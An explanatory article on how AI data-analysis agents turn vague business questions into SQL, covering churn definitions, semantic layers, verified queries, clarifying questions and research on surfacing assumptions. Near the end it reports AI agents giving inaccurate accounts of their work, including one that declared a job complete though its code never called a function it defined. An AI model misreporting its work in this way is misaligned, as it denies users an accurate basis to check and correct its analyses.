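# Human checks on AI-generated data analysis: visible code, stated assumptions, logs and the risk of automated conclusions

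## How an AI analytics tool turns a question into a result

An AI analytics tool is software that takes a question in ordinary language and answers it by writing and running code on data. A shop manager types "Why did returns go up in March?" and minutes later gets a table, a chart and a few sentences of commentary. A few years ago, the manager would have sent the question to an analyst, who would have found the right data, written a small program to do the calculations and reported back. The tool now does this work, and the person asking may not be able to read its code.

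The request is what the user typed. The generated code is the program the tool wrote and ran to answer it, and the result is the number, table or chart the code produced. The log records, in order, everything the tool ran and got back, including attempts it dropped. A tool can display any one of these without the others.

An AI analytics tool uses a language model, an agent and SQL. A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, produces new text by predicting one fragment after another. It can write a database query but cannot run one by itself. An agent is a language model plus ordinary software, called a harness, that passes the model's text to tools such as a database connection, feeds the output back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is done. SQL (Structured Query Language) is the usual language for getting data out of a database. An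 SQL query specifies which tables to read, which rows to keep, how to combine them and what calculations to do.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of research on data agents, write the cycle down formally. An agent starts with a task in ordinary language and data in some initial state, and produces a sequence:

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

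Each a is an action, such as running a query. Each o is the observation that action returns, such as rows, a statistical summary or an error message. Each D is the state of the data afterwards, and R is the finished product, such as a report. Every action depends on the history before it, so nobody, including the tool's maker, can list all the steps in advance. A user who receives only R gets the last item in what may be a long sequence. A complete log would contain all the actions and observations that led to R.

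### OpenAI's in-house data agent

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has described one such tool in more detail than most companies offer. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that the company's data platform holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 internal users. They don't say how many people use the agent. Employees can ask the agent questions in the chat program Slack, on a web page or inside their programming tools.

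Among 70,000 datasets, finding the right table can take longer than the analysis. One employee complained that many tables looked nearly the same, though only some included logged-out users. Anyone who counts users from the wrong table gets a wrong total, even with a carefully written query. A language model given only the column names cannot tell such tables apart.

The engineers therefore built six layers of context, meaning information that the harness puts in front of the model along with the request:

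1. Table usage: column names, data types, the links between tables, and past queries that show which tables people usually combine.
2. Human annotations: notes in which people who know a table explain its business meaning and its known traps.
3. Code enrichment: Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads the programs that build each table and records what the table contains, what it leaves out and how often it changes.
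4. Institutional knowledge: Slack threads and company documents about product launches, outages, code names and the official definitions of key figures.
5. Memory: corrections from earlier conversations. The agent once could not filter for a particular experiment, because the filter had to match one exact string of text, and a saved correction supplied it.
6. Runtime context: live queries to the database, for when the other layers hold nothing on a table or hold something stale.

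Xu and colleagues, who built the agent, illustrate the effect of memory with a question about daily logged-in users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory and was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. This is a single example that they picked themselves, and it measures only speed.

*How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, a June 2026 report in the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, says that the platform had grown to 90,000 datasets and about 4,000 users by May, and that the agent ran on a newer model, GPT-5.5, with the same six layers. The newsletter interviewed Emma Tang, who heads the data platform team, and her lessons were mostly about leaving things out. The team first connected the agent to around 40 tools, but the model kept picking the wrong one; it did better with about 13. Giving it all past queries also failed, because most were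 throwaway explorations. The team now ranks the queries, with those behind heavily used dashboards at the top.

### One analysis, step by step

Xu and colleagues illustrate the agent with a question about which pairs of pickup and drop-off ZIP codes in New York have the least reliable taxi journeys, and when their travel times vary. The least reliable journeys are those with the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times.

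The agent first has to turn the request into something a database can compute, which "typical" and "worst-case" are not. In OpenAI's example, the agent used the 50th and 95th percentiles of travel time and measured unreliability as the difference between them. Half of trips take less time than the 50th percentile, or median, and 95 in 100 take less than the 95th. If a request is unclear or incomplete, the agent asks a clarifying question and applies a default if no reply comes. For example, it may use the last seven or 30 days to answer a question about business growth that gives no dates. An assumption is a choice that the tool makes because the request did not settle it. The user sees any clarifying question and later a summary of the assumptions, but normally not the other readings of the request that the model might equally have chosen.

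The harness then searches for tables. It converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compares it with a stored vector for each table's description. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The harness combines this with a search for exact words and gives the model the best matches. In a March 2026 interview with the news site VentureBeat, Tang called finding the right table "the biggest problem with this agent". The model tended to pick a plausible table and start the analysis at once. Her team instructed it to check more sources first, and she reported better results the longer the agent spent comparing tables. The user can see which tables the agent selected and why, but neither the user nor the model can see a table that no search returned.

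The model then writes the code. For the main part of the taxi question, a query with invented table and column names might look like this:

```sql
SELECT pickup_zip, dropoff_zip,
       PERCENTILE_CONT(0.95) WITHIN GROUP (ORDER BY minutes)
     - PERCENTILE_CONT(0.50) WITHIN GROUP (ORDER BY minutes) AS gap
FROM taxi_trips
GROUP BY pickup_zip, dropoff_zip
ORDER BY gap DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

The query groups the trips by start and end, subtracts the median time from the 95th percentile in each group, and lists the ten pairs with the largest gaps. Queries at OpenAI can be far longer. Xu and colleagues show one of more than 180 lines and note that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. According to ByteByteGo, the agent's reply includes the SQL it ran and the tables it drew on, so a user who reads SQL can inspect both. But the user would not normally have the old queries, notes and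 memories that steered the model towards this code.

The database runs the code. The agent has the same access rights as the person asking, and if those are insufficient, it either reports the problem or uses other datasets that the person is allowed to access. Two colleagues with different permissions could therefore ask the same question and get figures from different tables. The user sees a progress line during the run and a link to the underlying results afterwards. Answers seldom include the intermediate tables that the code creates and then discards.

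The first attempt often fails. The database may return an error message, or a query may return zero rows because of a wrong filter or a wrong join (a join matches the rows of one table with those of another). The model receives this output, looks for the cause, rewrites the query and tries again. Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage that this "shifts iteration from the user into the agent itself", and it is surely faster. But an analyst who works through such failures by hand also learns where the data are fragile, while a user who sees only the finished answer does not. OpenAI's agent streams its intermediate reasoning, so a user who watches can follow the attempts and interrupt. Other users can see the discarded attempts only in a log, if the tool keeps one and lets them open it. The model also retries only when something looks wrong, so this process misses silent errors, which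 raise no error message and leave a plausible result.

Last, the model writes the answer. OpenAI's agent puts a summary of its assumptions and steps beside each answer. This summary is an explanation, meaning the tool's description in words of what its code does. The same model writes both the code and the explanation, which is shorter than the sequence of actions behind it and may differ from the code. Finally, the agent rates its own performance. Tang called it "fairly good" at this but gave no figure.

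### Who uses such tools, and for what

In March 2026 OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had no plans to turn the agent into a product, but six months later it launched the Data agent in ChatGPT Work, its workplace product. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI, described the new agent as a generalised version of the internal tool. OpenAI has checked the new agent against its own data tools but has published no accuracy figure for it. According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), nearly all of its product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing staff use data agents in ChatGPT Work to analyse company data themselves.

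A firm that sells the tool is not a typical workplace. The best figures for US workers in general come from two surveys, both of which ask about something broader than AI analytics tools. Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 18% of those workers used it for data science or analytics, which comes to about 9% of all workers. The government's figures are somewhat higher. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which draws on a sample of about 136,000 households, reports that in March 2026 about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* gives 21% for data analysis or visualization but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all workers or only of those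 who use AI. If it is a share of those who use AI, it comes to about 12% of all workers.

Perhaps one US worker in ten, and at most about one in five, uses AI for some kind of data analysis. Some of them have probably only pasted a small table into a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, 75% of the people who use AI for data science or analytics said it had helped their productivity, but that doesn't show whether their analyses were correct.

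The newer tools also do more than answer questions. OpenAI's product can recommend next steps, send the findings by Slack or email, and carry out actions in other programs once the user approves them. OpenAI's help page, *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex*, tells users to check the source, time period, filters and metric definition before they rely on a result. The checking is therefore left to the person who asked the question, who may have used the tool because they had no analyst.

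A result, as defined above, is only what the code produced. A conclusion is a claim about the world that someone draws from the result, and a decision is an action that someone takes based on the conclusion. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the recorded use of connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services, dipped in December 2025. The dip was a result. "People are using connectors less" would have been a conclusion, and the dip did not support it because a logging fault that began on 13 November had left some usage uncounted, as the agent explained when an employee asked. Cutting the connector budget because of the dip would have been a decision.

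## What a question leaves open and who settles it

"What was churn last quarter?" sounds like a question with one answer. Churn is the share of its customers that a firm loses over a period. Suppose that a firm had 1,000 customers at the start of the quarter and that 200 more joined. Of the original customers 90 left, 25 of them only pausing their subscriptions, and 30 of the new ones left too. An AI analytics tool could then report any of these figures without making a mistake:

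| Churn | Calculation | What it measures | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 65 / 1,000 | Original customers who left for good | A product manager who wants to know how many established customers gave up on the product |
| 9% | 90 / 1,000 | Original customers who left or paused | A finance team working out how much of the opening customer base stopped paying |
| 10% | 120 / 1,200 | All who left or paused, out of everyone who was a customer at any point in the quarter | A support team that looks after old and new customers alike |
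| 12% | 120 / 1,000 | All who left or paused, relative to the opening number | A sales team that must replace every departure to keep the firm the same size |

The 12% is not a true share, because 30 of the 120 people who left were never among the 1,000 customers at the start. In a firm with many short-lived customers, it could exceed 100%. But the sales team can still use it to see that it needs 12 new customers for every 100 the firm started with to replace those who left. Some firms would divide by the average of the opening and closing numbers instead. This firm closed the quarter with 1,080 customers, so the average is 1,040 and churn is 11.5%.

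"Last quarter" is also ambiguous. Databricks sells a data platform with an AI analytics tool called Genie, and its *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* gives the example of a firm whose first fiscal quarter runs from February to April. If someone at that firm asks in early December about last quarter, they could mean calendar Q3 (July to September) or fiscal Q3 (August to October).

### Request, specification and code

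The request here is five words long, while the specification is the full set of choices that fixes what the tool calculates, on which data and how. The central part of the specification is the estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity an analysis is meant to find. Defining an estimand means stating which customers to include, which event to count, over what period, and how to turn the count into a figure. For the 9% reading, the estimand is the share of customers with a subscription on 1 July who cancelled or paused it by 30 September.

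Two analysts who agree on that estimand can still get different numbers if one uses billing records and the other uses a sales database with duplicate accounts. Even a complete specification can fail to measure its estimand. If the billing system records a departure only when the paid month runs out, it counts a customer who cancels on 28 September as an October loss.

The code carries out the specification but doesn't contain all of it. This query, with invented table and column names, takes the customers whom the firm had on 1 July and calculates what fraction of them have a leaving date in the following three months:

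```sql
SELECT 1.0 * COUNT(*) FILTER (
         WHERE left_on BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30')
       / COUNT(*) AS churn
FROM customers
WHERE joined_on < '2026-07-01'
  AND (left_on IS NULL OR left_on >= '2026-07-01');
```

The query returns 9% if the firm's system gives paused accounts a leaving date and 6.5% if it doesn't. The code doesn't show which case applies, because that depends on how the firm fills in the table. If paused accounts do have a leaving date, changing one condition to include people who joined during the quarter raises the answer to 10%.

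A database cannot run a query until every choice the question left open has been settled, and the model settles any that nobody else has. A firm has three ways to avoid leaving these choices to the model. It can fix the definitions of its metrics, have an analyst approve whole queries, or have the tool prompt the user to choose.

### Definitions fixed in advance

A semantic layer is a set of definitions between the users and the raw tables. Someone in the firm decides once how to calculate churn and stores the formula, and the tool uses it whenever someone asks about churn. Snowflake, another seller of data platforms, has built its question-answering tool Cortex Analyst around such definitions. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, a bare list of tables and columns doesn't show how a business defines its metrics. A firm also can't simply borrow another firm's definitions. Snowflake's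 *Behind the Build*, an account of an AI assistant for the company's own sales staff, gives "active customers" as a term whose meaning differs from one company to the next.

A stored definition makes answers consistent, but the person who writes it determines whether those answers match what users meant. Mismatches can easily occur, even in vendors' own samples. A sample file in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* defines profit as the amount of a sale minus its cost and lists "net income" as a synonym. To an accountant, net income is what remains after all expenses, including interest and tax. A user of that file who asked for net income would get a different and probably much larger number.

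Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* contains a sample definition of "win rate", the share of sales opportunities that end in a sale. It divides the deals won by all deals in the table, including those still open. With 30 deals won, 30 lost and 40 undecided, the result is 30%, but a sales manager who counts only finished deals would expect 50%. Databricks recommends writing such definitions in SQL rather than in plain words because Genie then applies them exactly as written, but this includes any questionable choice of denominator.

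Looker, Google's product for business reporting, leaves the least to the model. Its developers define metrics such as revenue and churn in a language called LookML. According to Google Cloud's *Conversational Analytics in Looker overview*, the model only picks the fields, filters, sort order and row limit, and Looker writes the SQL from the definitions. The model therefore cannot change the formula for churn in the query, but it still has to decide which field a word refers to. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a user asks for the "top customers" and the agent ranks customers by how much they use the product. A firm that meant the customers who pay the most would get the wrong list, even though the SQL was correct.

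Someone also has to write and maintain these definitions. Databricks allows up to 200 definitions, table descriptions and join rules per agent. Software can draft them. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes how Cortex Analyst can take an approved query about last month's active users, work out what "active" means in it, and suggest that meaning as a general filter. If a person accepts the suggestion, a definition chosen for one question then applies to many others. In a post about its software for drafting definitions, Snowflake admits that users had to decide on each of 50 suggestions separately, and often had to leave the editor and query the data to judge whether a definition matched their firm's practice.

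### Queries that an analyst has approved

An approved query specifies the whole calculation for an expected question, including its filters and dates. Snowflake calls such queries verified queries. Each entry contains a question in ordinary language and the SQL that answers it, and may also record who checked it and when. When a user asks a similar question, Snowflake's tool uses the stored query to generate new SQL, so the query that runs may differ from the approved one.

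According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, a manual for developers who build the tool into their own programs, a reply with SQL has a field for the verified query the tool used. The field also gives the name of the person who verified the query and the date they did so, if the firm recorded them. It is empty if the tool used no verified query. The developer decides whether to show this information to the person who asked. Snowflake's assistant for its own sales staff marks answers that use a verified query with a shield with a tick and the words "This response is based on a verified query", and it leaves the shield off other answers.

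Databricks is stricter about which answers it marks as verified. In Genie's chat mode, an answer gets the mark only if Genie ran the exact text of an approved query that has a blank for a value such as a region, or called an approved SQL function. If the question is only similar to one that an approved query answers, Genie uses that query as an example to write new SQL, and the answer isn't marked. The mark shows that the SQL was approved, but the SQL may still not answer the user's question. Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data* warns that Genie occasionally matches a question to the wrong approved query. Someone who asks how many customers cancelled for good could then see a verified figure that includes customers who only paused.

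Looker's equivalent is the golden query, which pairs a typical question with a checked Looker query. Google Cloud says these examples make the agent more accurate, but doesn't mention any label showing users when the agent has followed one.

None of these manuals describes a message that warns the user when no approved query applies. The user has to notice that the shield is missing, which is hard for anyone who has never seen it. Users can also check the answer itself for clues. Snowflake's sample replies open with a sentence on how the tool interpreted the question, and Databricks lets users open the steps, filters and SQL behind an answer. Databricks also warns that the same question can produce different outputs at different times. Without a fixed definition, if two colleagues ask about churn on the same morning, one could get 9% and the other 10%.

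### Clarifying questions

The remaining option is for the tool to ask the user. If someone wants to know how many customers were lost over a year, Databricks writes, Genie may lack a definition of churn and "could respond with a clarifying question or state its limitations". "Could" is accurate, because Genie can ask follow-up questions if it cannot generate an answer, according to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*. Similarly, according to Snowflake, Cortex Analyst offers alternative questions, such as "which company had the most revenue?" and "which company placed the most orders?", only if the request was ambiguous and the tool could not return any SQL.

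Both rules cover cases where the model gets stuck, but ambiguity seldom stops a model from writing SQL. The churn query above runs without error. If the table has a column named "churned", the model is even less likely to stop.

Firms can therefore instruct the tool to ask for missing details. Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* gives an example rule that requests the product type whenever a question about users lacks one. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* recommends that the instruction name the topic and the required details, tell the tool to ask when any are missing, and give the wording of the question. Its sample rule applies when a question about sales performance omits the time range, the sales channel or the performance measures. However, the sample question asks only for the time range and the channel, and leaves out the measures, which are probably the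 most important choice. Such rules also catch only the gaps that their writers foresaw. OpenAI's in-house agent relies more on the model's judgement of what is unclear, and uses defaults when users do not reply.

Researchers have studied the problem under the name text-to-SQL, the translation of ordinary language into database queries. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) defines ambiguity formally. A question q is ambiguous, given a database structure S, if it corresponds to a set of plausible queries

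{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}, with k greater than 1,

rather than to a single one. Expected information gain, the measure in the title, is the average amount by which the answer to a question reduces uncertainty. The churn example shows how it can rank questions. Four equally likely readings amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether customers who joined during the quarter count leaves two readings whatever the answer, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking whether a pause counts as leaving leaves one reading if the user says no (a chance of 1 in 4) and three if the user says yes. The expected remainder is ¾ × log₂ 3, about 1.19 bits, and the gain only 0.81. The tool should ask about the newcomers first, and one more question then settles the matter. But the calculation covers only the readings on the list. If the tool never thought of dividing by the average number of customers, no answer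 will lead it to 11.5%.

It is unclear how often real questions have several readings. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, says that users often give vague or incomplete instructions. That claim is plausible but doesn't give a rate. Test sets don't provide one either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) used 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones, but that mix doesn't show how common ambiguous questions are in a workplace. To measure the rate, researchers would need a sample of requests from ordinary users and a way to find out what each user meant.

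There is more evidence on whether models ask, and it suggests they usually don't. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which gather sources and write reports, on requests with key information missing. The agents most often answered with no sign of having noticed the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking, and stating it did not guarantee a better answer. These findings may not carry over fully to databases.

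The two studies seem to disagree about how much ambiguity models detect. A remark in *ConDABench* (2025), a test of data analysis in conversation, suggests that both can be right, because models can list several readings of a question when asked but rarely do so unprompted. One reading is usually slightly more likely than the rest, and the model uses it. Asked for a "growth rate", it may return revenue growth over the past year when the user meant growth in customer numbers.

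Asking clarifying questions helps. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers told an agent to ask a set number of them before it submitted its SQL. Its queries gave the correct result 64.9% of the time with two questions and 88.9% with ten. That gain, about three percentage points for each extra question, shows that agents left to themselves stop asking too early. But few managers would answer ten questions to get one figure, and *Beyond Correctness* itself calls the approach inefficient.

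What the tool asks about matters as well. *Asking but Missing* (2026) describes cases in which a model asked several questions, received answers, and still got the wrong result because it never raised the choice that mattered. In one case it did not ask who counts as an account holder, and in another it did not ask which quantity to rank by. In a third, it did not check whether a summary row in the data was a valid entry, an omission that can lead an analysis to report "All regions" as the best-selling region. The researchers could trace such omissions because the programs used pandas, a Python library in which an analysis is a series of separate operations on a table. Each choice about ranking or filtering corresponds to a particular operation, which they compared with the same operation in a reference program. A user has no reference program, and after several sensible questions may well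 assume that the tool has covered everything.

*AmbiSQL* (2025) handles ambiguity more systematically. It searches the request for ambiguous phrases, sorts them by type, and turns each into a question, often with a relevant extract from the database structure. It then rewrites the request to include the answers before passing it on for translation into SQL. This leaves a fuller request that someone else can read, though the system can still miss an ambiguous phrase that looks clear.

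### When the user does not know

Clarifying questions work if the user has an answer. A manager who has just taken over the monthly report may never have thought about whether a pause counts as a loss. If the tool asks, the manager will guess, and the conversation will record the guess as the user's decision. The experiments above cannot show how to treat such a person, because *Beyond Correctness* and *Asking but Missing* both score a result against a reference, which assumes that one reading is right.

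Some tools avoid the difficulty by expecting a more specific question. Databricks lists "What are the best sales regions?" among the questions that Genie cannot process effectively, and "Which sales regions generated the most profit?" among those it can. The hard part is deciding that "best" means "most profitable", and that is left to the user. Databricks says Genie's newer agent mode accepts open-ended questions and runs several queries to explore them. But the model then has even more choices to make.

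Asking about the purpose is more promising. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* suggests that an agent told to "analyze sales trends" should ask whether the goal is to find the top products, look for areas of growth or explain a recent dip. People often know what they need a number for even when they cannot define it. A manager who needs to know how many customers the sales team must replace should get the 12%, without having to discuss denominators. But "it's for the board" gives the tool little help, because the board will compare the figure with last quarter's. The right reading is whichever one the firm used then, and the tool can find that only in a stored definition or an old query. If neither exists, the manager can send the question to someone who knows. Genie has a button for asking the people who maintain the agent to review an answer, though the user presses it after the answer has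 arrived.

The tool could also calculate every reading of the question it can identify, since extra queries take little time. Suppose the firm has agreed to act if churn exceeds 5%. All four figures are above that, so the manager doesn't need to choose a definition. If the limit is 8%, only the 6.5% figure falls below it, and the decision depends on whether 25 paused customers are coming back. That is a question about customers rather than SQL, so the manager can look into it. The drawback is that someone whose bonus depends on low churn can pick the lowest of the four figures.

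## Assumptions the tool makes and how it can state them

When neither the user nor a stored definition settles a choice, the model makes an assumption. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a testable definition. An assumption is something the request does not state but the code treats as true, where a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the program's behavior on at least one possible input. A variable's name is therefore not an assumption, because changing it doesn't affect any result. A mistake isn't one either, because the mistaken code doesn't satisfy the request.

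Assumptions can be hard to separate from mistakes. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) gave 236 requests about finance, staffing and public safety to an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In 153 cases (65%), the SQL ran but, in the researchers' judgement, calculated something other than what the request meant. For example, when a request asked for the road intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by total deaths instead of a rate. The researchers' correction, deaths divided by collisions, is also an assumption, since a traffic planner might want deaths per passing vehicle. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can tell from the request alone what the user left out.

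Assumptions in data analysis fall into four kinds, illustrated here with requests from Mahmud and Kandogan's study:

| What the tool assumes | Request | Assumption | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a column means | Total repayment on a loan | The "payments" column leaves out the sum borrowed, so the tool adds it | Whoever maintains the table |
| Which records count | Severe collisions | "Severe" means ten or more injuries | The person who asked |
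| Which method fits | Highest fatality rate | Deaths per collision | An analyst who knows the subject |
| What is true about the world | Reportable transactions | The reporting rule starts at 50,000 | Someone who knows the rule |

Assumptions about columns and about the world can be false. Suppose a customer borrows 12,000 and pays it back in 24 instalments of 550. The customer repays 13,200, but code that adds the loan to the instalments gives 25,200. If the tool asks the user what the column contains, the user may only guess. But the user is the right person to ask what counts as severe, because that depends on why they want to know.

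### Letting users edit the assumptions

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to show users the tool's assumptions in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They first observed 15 people who regularly analyse data as they used ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption. ChatGPT's replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and a session had about 20 replies. Participants lost track of the assumptions as they accumulated and asked for an undo button.

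The team then built two interfaces. Phasewise lists assumptions about each relevant column, then a plan in words, then the code, and the user can edit each part before the next appears. Stepwise divides the task into small steps and, for each step, shows the code and a few editable assumptions. The team compared both with an ordinary chat interface, which also listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

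Eighteen people proficient in Python worked on two tasks with each of the three interfaces. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the model, working alone, failed every task in ten trial runs. One task asked for the top five highly rated Nivea products, and the model overlooked the brand's sub-brands. Another asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the model accepted "Unknown" as a genre.

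Participants felt more in control with both new interfaces and found it easier to check and correct the analysis, but they did not do measurably better. Out of 36 attempts per interface, they failed to finish one with chat, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise. The average time was 543 seconds with chat, 658 with Phasewise and 588 with Stepwise. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained, although the experimenter had told them that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. The experimenter then gave them a hint. This happened 13 times with chat, ten with Phasewise and eight with Stepwise. Participants needed fewer hints with the new interfaces, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

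The chat interface also listed its assumptions, so the experiment measured the benefit of editing them but not how much stating them helps. One participant said that with a fixed list they would "just go with it", so editing may at least make people more critical. The interfaces also had two faults that matter for any such tool: participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise, and the model sometimes ignored an edited assumption when it wrote the code.

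Later work has applied the idea more widely. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) presents answers to open-ended questions as a series of decisions that people can see and change. Other researchers have derived the list from the finished code, so that it describes what the program does rather than the model's plan.

### Listing assumptions from the finished code

Wu's system gives a language model the request and the code and asks it to list every assumption (a decision that the request did not require) with a realistic alternative. The model adds a confidence score and a severity rating, and a separate step links each assumption to the lines of code that implement it. The developer can then confirm or change the assumptions one by one.

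The system deals with code in general, where even short programs contain several assumptions. Asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stop at the first pair, and return an empty list if no pair exists. Across 180 tasks, with programs averaging about 11 lines, Wu counts 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task. GPT-4o produced that count, and two developers checked the assumptions for only 30 of the tasks. They kept 109 of 111, but nobody checked the other 567.

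Wu scores other models against this reference list. Precision P is the share of a model's listed assumptions that match the reference, recall R is the share of the reference that the model finds, and the F₁ score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best combination of open models scores 0.816 when an assumption only has to belong to the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when the description must also name the same decision. GPT-4o scores higher, but against its own list. A user of such a list would therefore miss some assumptions and read about others that aren't in the code. In one of Wu's examples, a model's output included a one-hour expiry for login tokens, though the code contained no expiry.

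The result doesn't transfer directly to AI analytics tools. Wu's six categories are input checks, data formats, error handling, storage, speed and security. None of them covers the meaning of a column in the user's data or which customers belong in a count, so the figure of 3.8 is weak evidence about a typical business query.

### Comparing the code with the request

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) also works from the finished code, but compares it with the request item by item. The analyses are in particle physics, where detectors record each collision, or event, as a list of the particles that came out. An analysis keeps the events that meet certain conditions and plots quantities for them, much as an SQL query filters rows before it calculates. The user writes the conditions, plots and outputs on a task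 card, which is much more detailed than the request most managers would type.

Before any code exists, a language model checks the card for ambiguity. It picks at most three risky phrases, explains why each could change the code, and offers two readings of each phrase, with a suggested rewording for each reading. For example, electrons and muons are both leptons, so "exactly one lepton" could mean exactly one particle counting both types together, or it could mean exactly one electron or exactly one muon. An event with one electron and one muon passes only under the second reading.

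The system then selects suitable functions from a library, writes the program, runs it and repairs it if it crashes. Next, a language model called the tracer rebuilds the specification from the code. For each item on the card, it finds the matching expression and follows its variables back to where the program defines them. For "at least 2 photons", it outputs the expression `len(photons) >= 2`, the function that reads the photons from the event record, and the line numbers. A reader can then see whether the program counts all photons or only those that passed an earlier filter.

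Last, the critique compares the card with the tracer's output, using the code as supporting evidence. It lists possible mismatches, such as a missing step, a wrong definition or a filter that is not in the card, and marks how serious each one looks. Hammad and Nojiri intend a person to inspect this list, not to treat it as a verdict on the program.

They tested the system with Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run locally, on five cards with ten runs each. All 50 programs ran on the first attempt, and a full cycle took about a minute and a half. Over 1,303 traced items, the tracer made 28 invented claims, ten omissions and two other errors. Those figures exclude certain numerical limits in filters, which the physicists assessed separately, finding that the tracer fully captured 49 of 90.

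A tracer can be accurate about the items on the card and still leave a serious error hidden. Hammad and Nojiri followed selected errors through the system, partly on a revised card. These are five of them, all from the 14B model:

| Error in the code | Runs with the error | Tracer exposed it | Critique identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the wrong particles | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong limit on the direction of muons | 10 of 10 | 10 | 9 |
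| Distance to the wrong jet (a spray of particles) | 8 of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Unrequested filter on top-quark mass | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrequested filter on distance | 3 of 10 | 0 | 1, and 1 in part |

The tracer never exposed an unrequested filter, probably because it works through the items on the card, and an extra filter matches none of them. In the most instructive case, the top-quark filter, the card specified a plot of the mass between 100 and 250 GeV, but the code also discarded every event outside that range. The equivalent in a business report would be deleting all orders above 100 from the whole report because a manager wanted one chart's axis to end at 100.

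The program kept 1,205 events with the filter and 1,777 without it. Nine of ten runs produced the lower number, so a user who repeated the request to check that the answer was stable would probably have trusted it. The one run with the right count left the requested plot empty. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, added the filter in all ten runs.

Hammad and Nojiri then clarified the card, and none of the three errors they were targeting came back in ten runs with the larger model. The new card fixed the distance to the wrong jet by defining which jet it meant. For the top-quark mass, the filter stopped being an error only because the card had been changed to request it.

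The ambiguity check was noisy as well. On seven cards, the larger model flagged 208 points, of which 47 concerned choices the card had left open and 143 concerned choices it had already settled. The check also missed important ambiguities. One card banned events with a certain type of jet but did not say whether the ban covered all jets or only those that had passed a filter. A version with no length limit flagged this in nine of ten runs, while the three-phrase version flagged it once.

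All the tests used short, single-file programs from one field, and experts had to write the library and the examples of known ambiguities. A firm would need its own library and examples. Stronger models may trace code better. Hammad and Nojiri measured what the reports contained but did not test whether physicists who read them catch more errors.

### When the list is too long, wrong or incomplete

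At Wu's average density of assumptions, the query of more than 180 lines that OpenAI published would contain about 60. This is a crude estimate, but even a tenth as many would be a lot to read for one figure. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI-written analyses, suggests that people who assess analyses of their own problems often look quickly for the key findings and don't fully check the methods. A shorter list helps only if it keeps the assumptions that matter, and a limit like the three phrases in Hammad and Nojiri's check can easily leave them out.

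People may also accept what they do read. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert analysts worked with agents that researchers had given random preferences. The analysts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and some of the options may have been equally good. Still, the result suggests that people treat a tool's stated choice as a recommendation.

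A tool can also state an assumption that doesn't match its code. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, quotes a user whose agent reported a job complete even though the program defined a function and never called it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report may describe the work inaccurately even when the task succeeds.

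Comparing the statement with the code catches some of these cases, but not all. Suppose a tool states that it left out paused customers, and its code removes every row with the status "paused", but the firm's database records those customers as "on hold". The statement matches the code and the code runs, but the filter removes nobody and the figure is wrong. The simplest safeguard is to give a count with each assumption, so that a manager who reads "left out paused customers: 0" knows something is wrong.

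Omitted steps are harder to catch. A program that never removes duplicate customers assumes there are none, but no line of code shows that assumption, so a model that lists assumptions from the code can easily miss it. Most of the errors in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tasks were omissions like this, such as failing to clean a column of ratings before ranking products by it.

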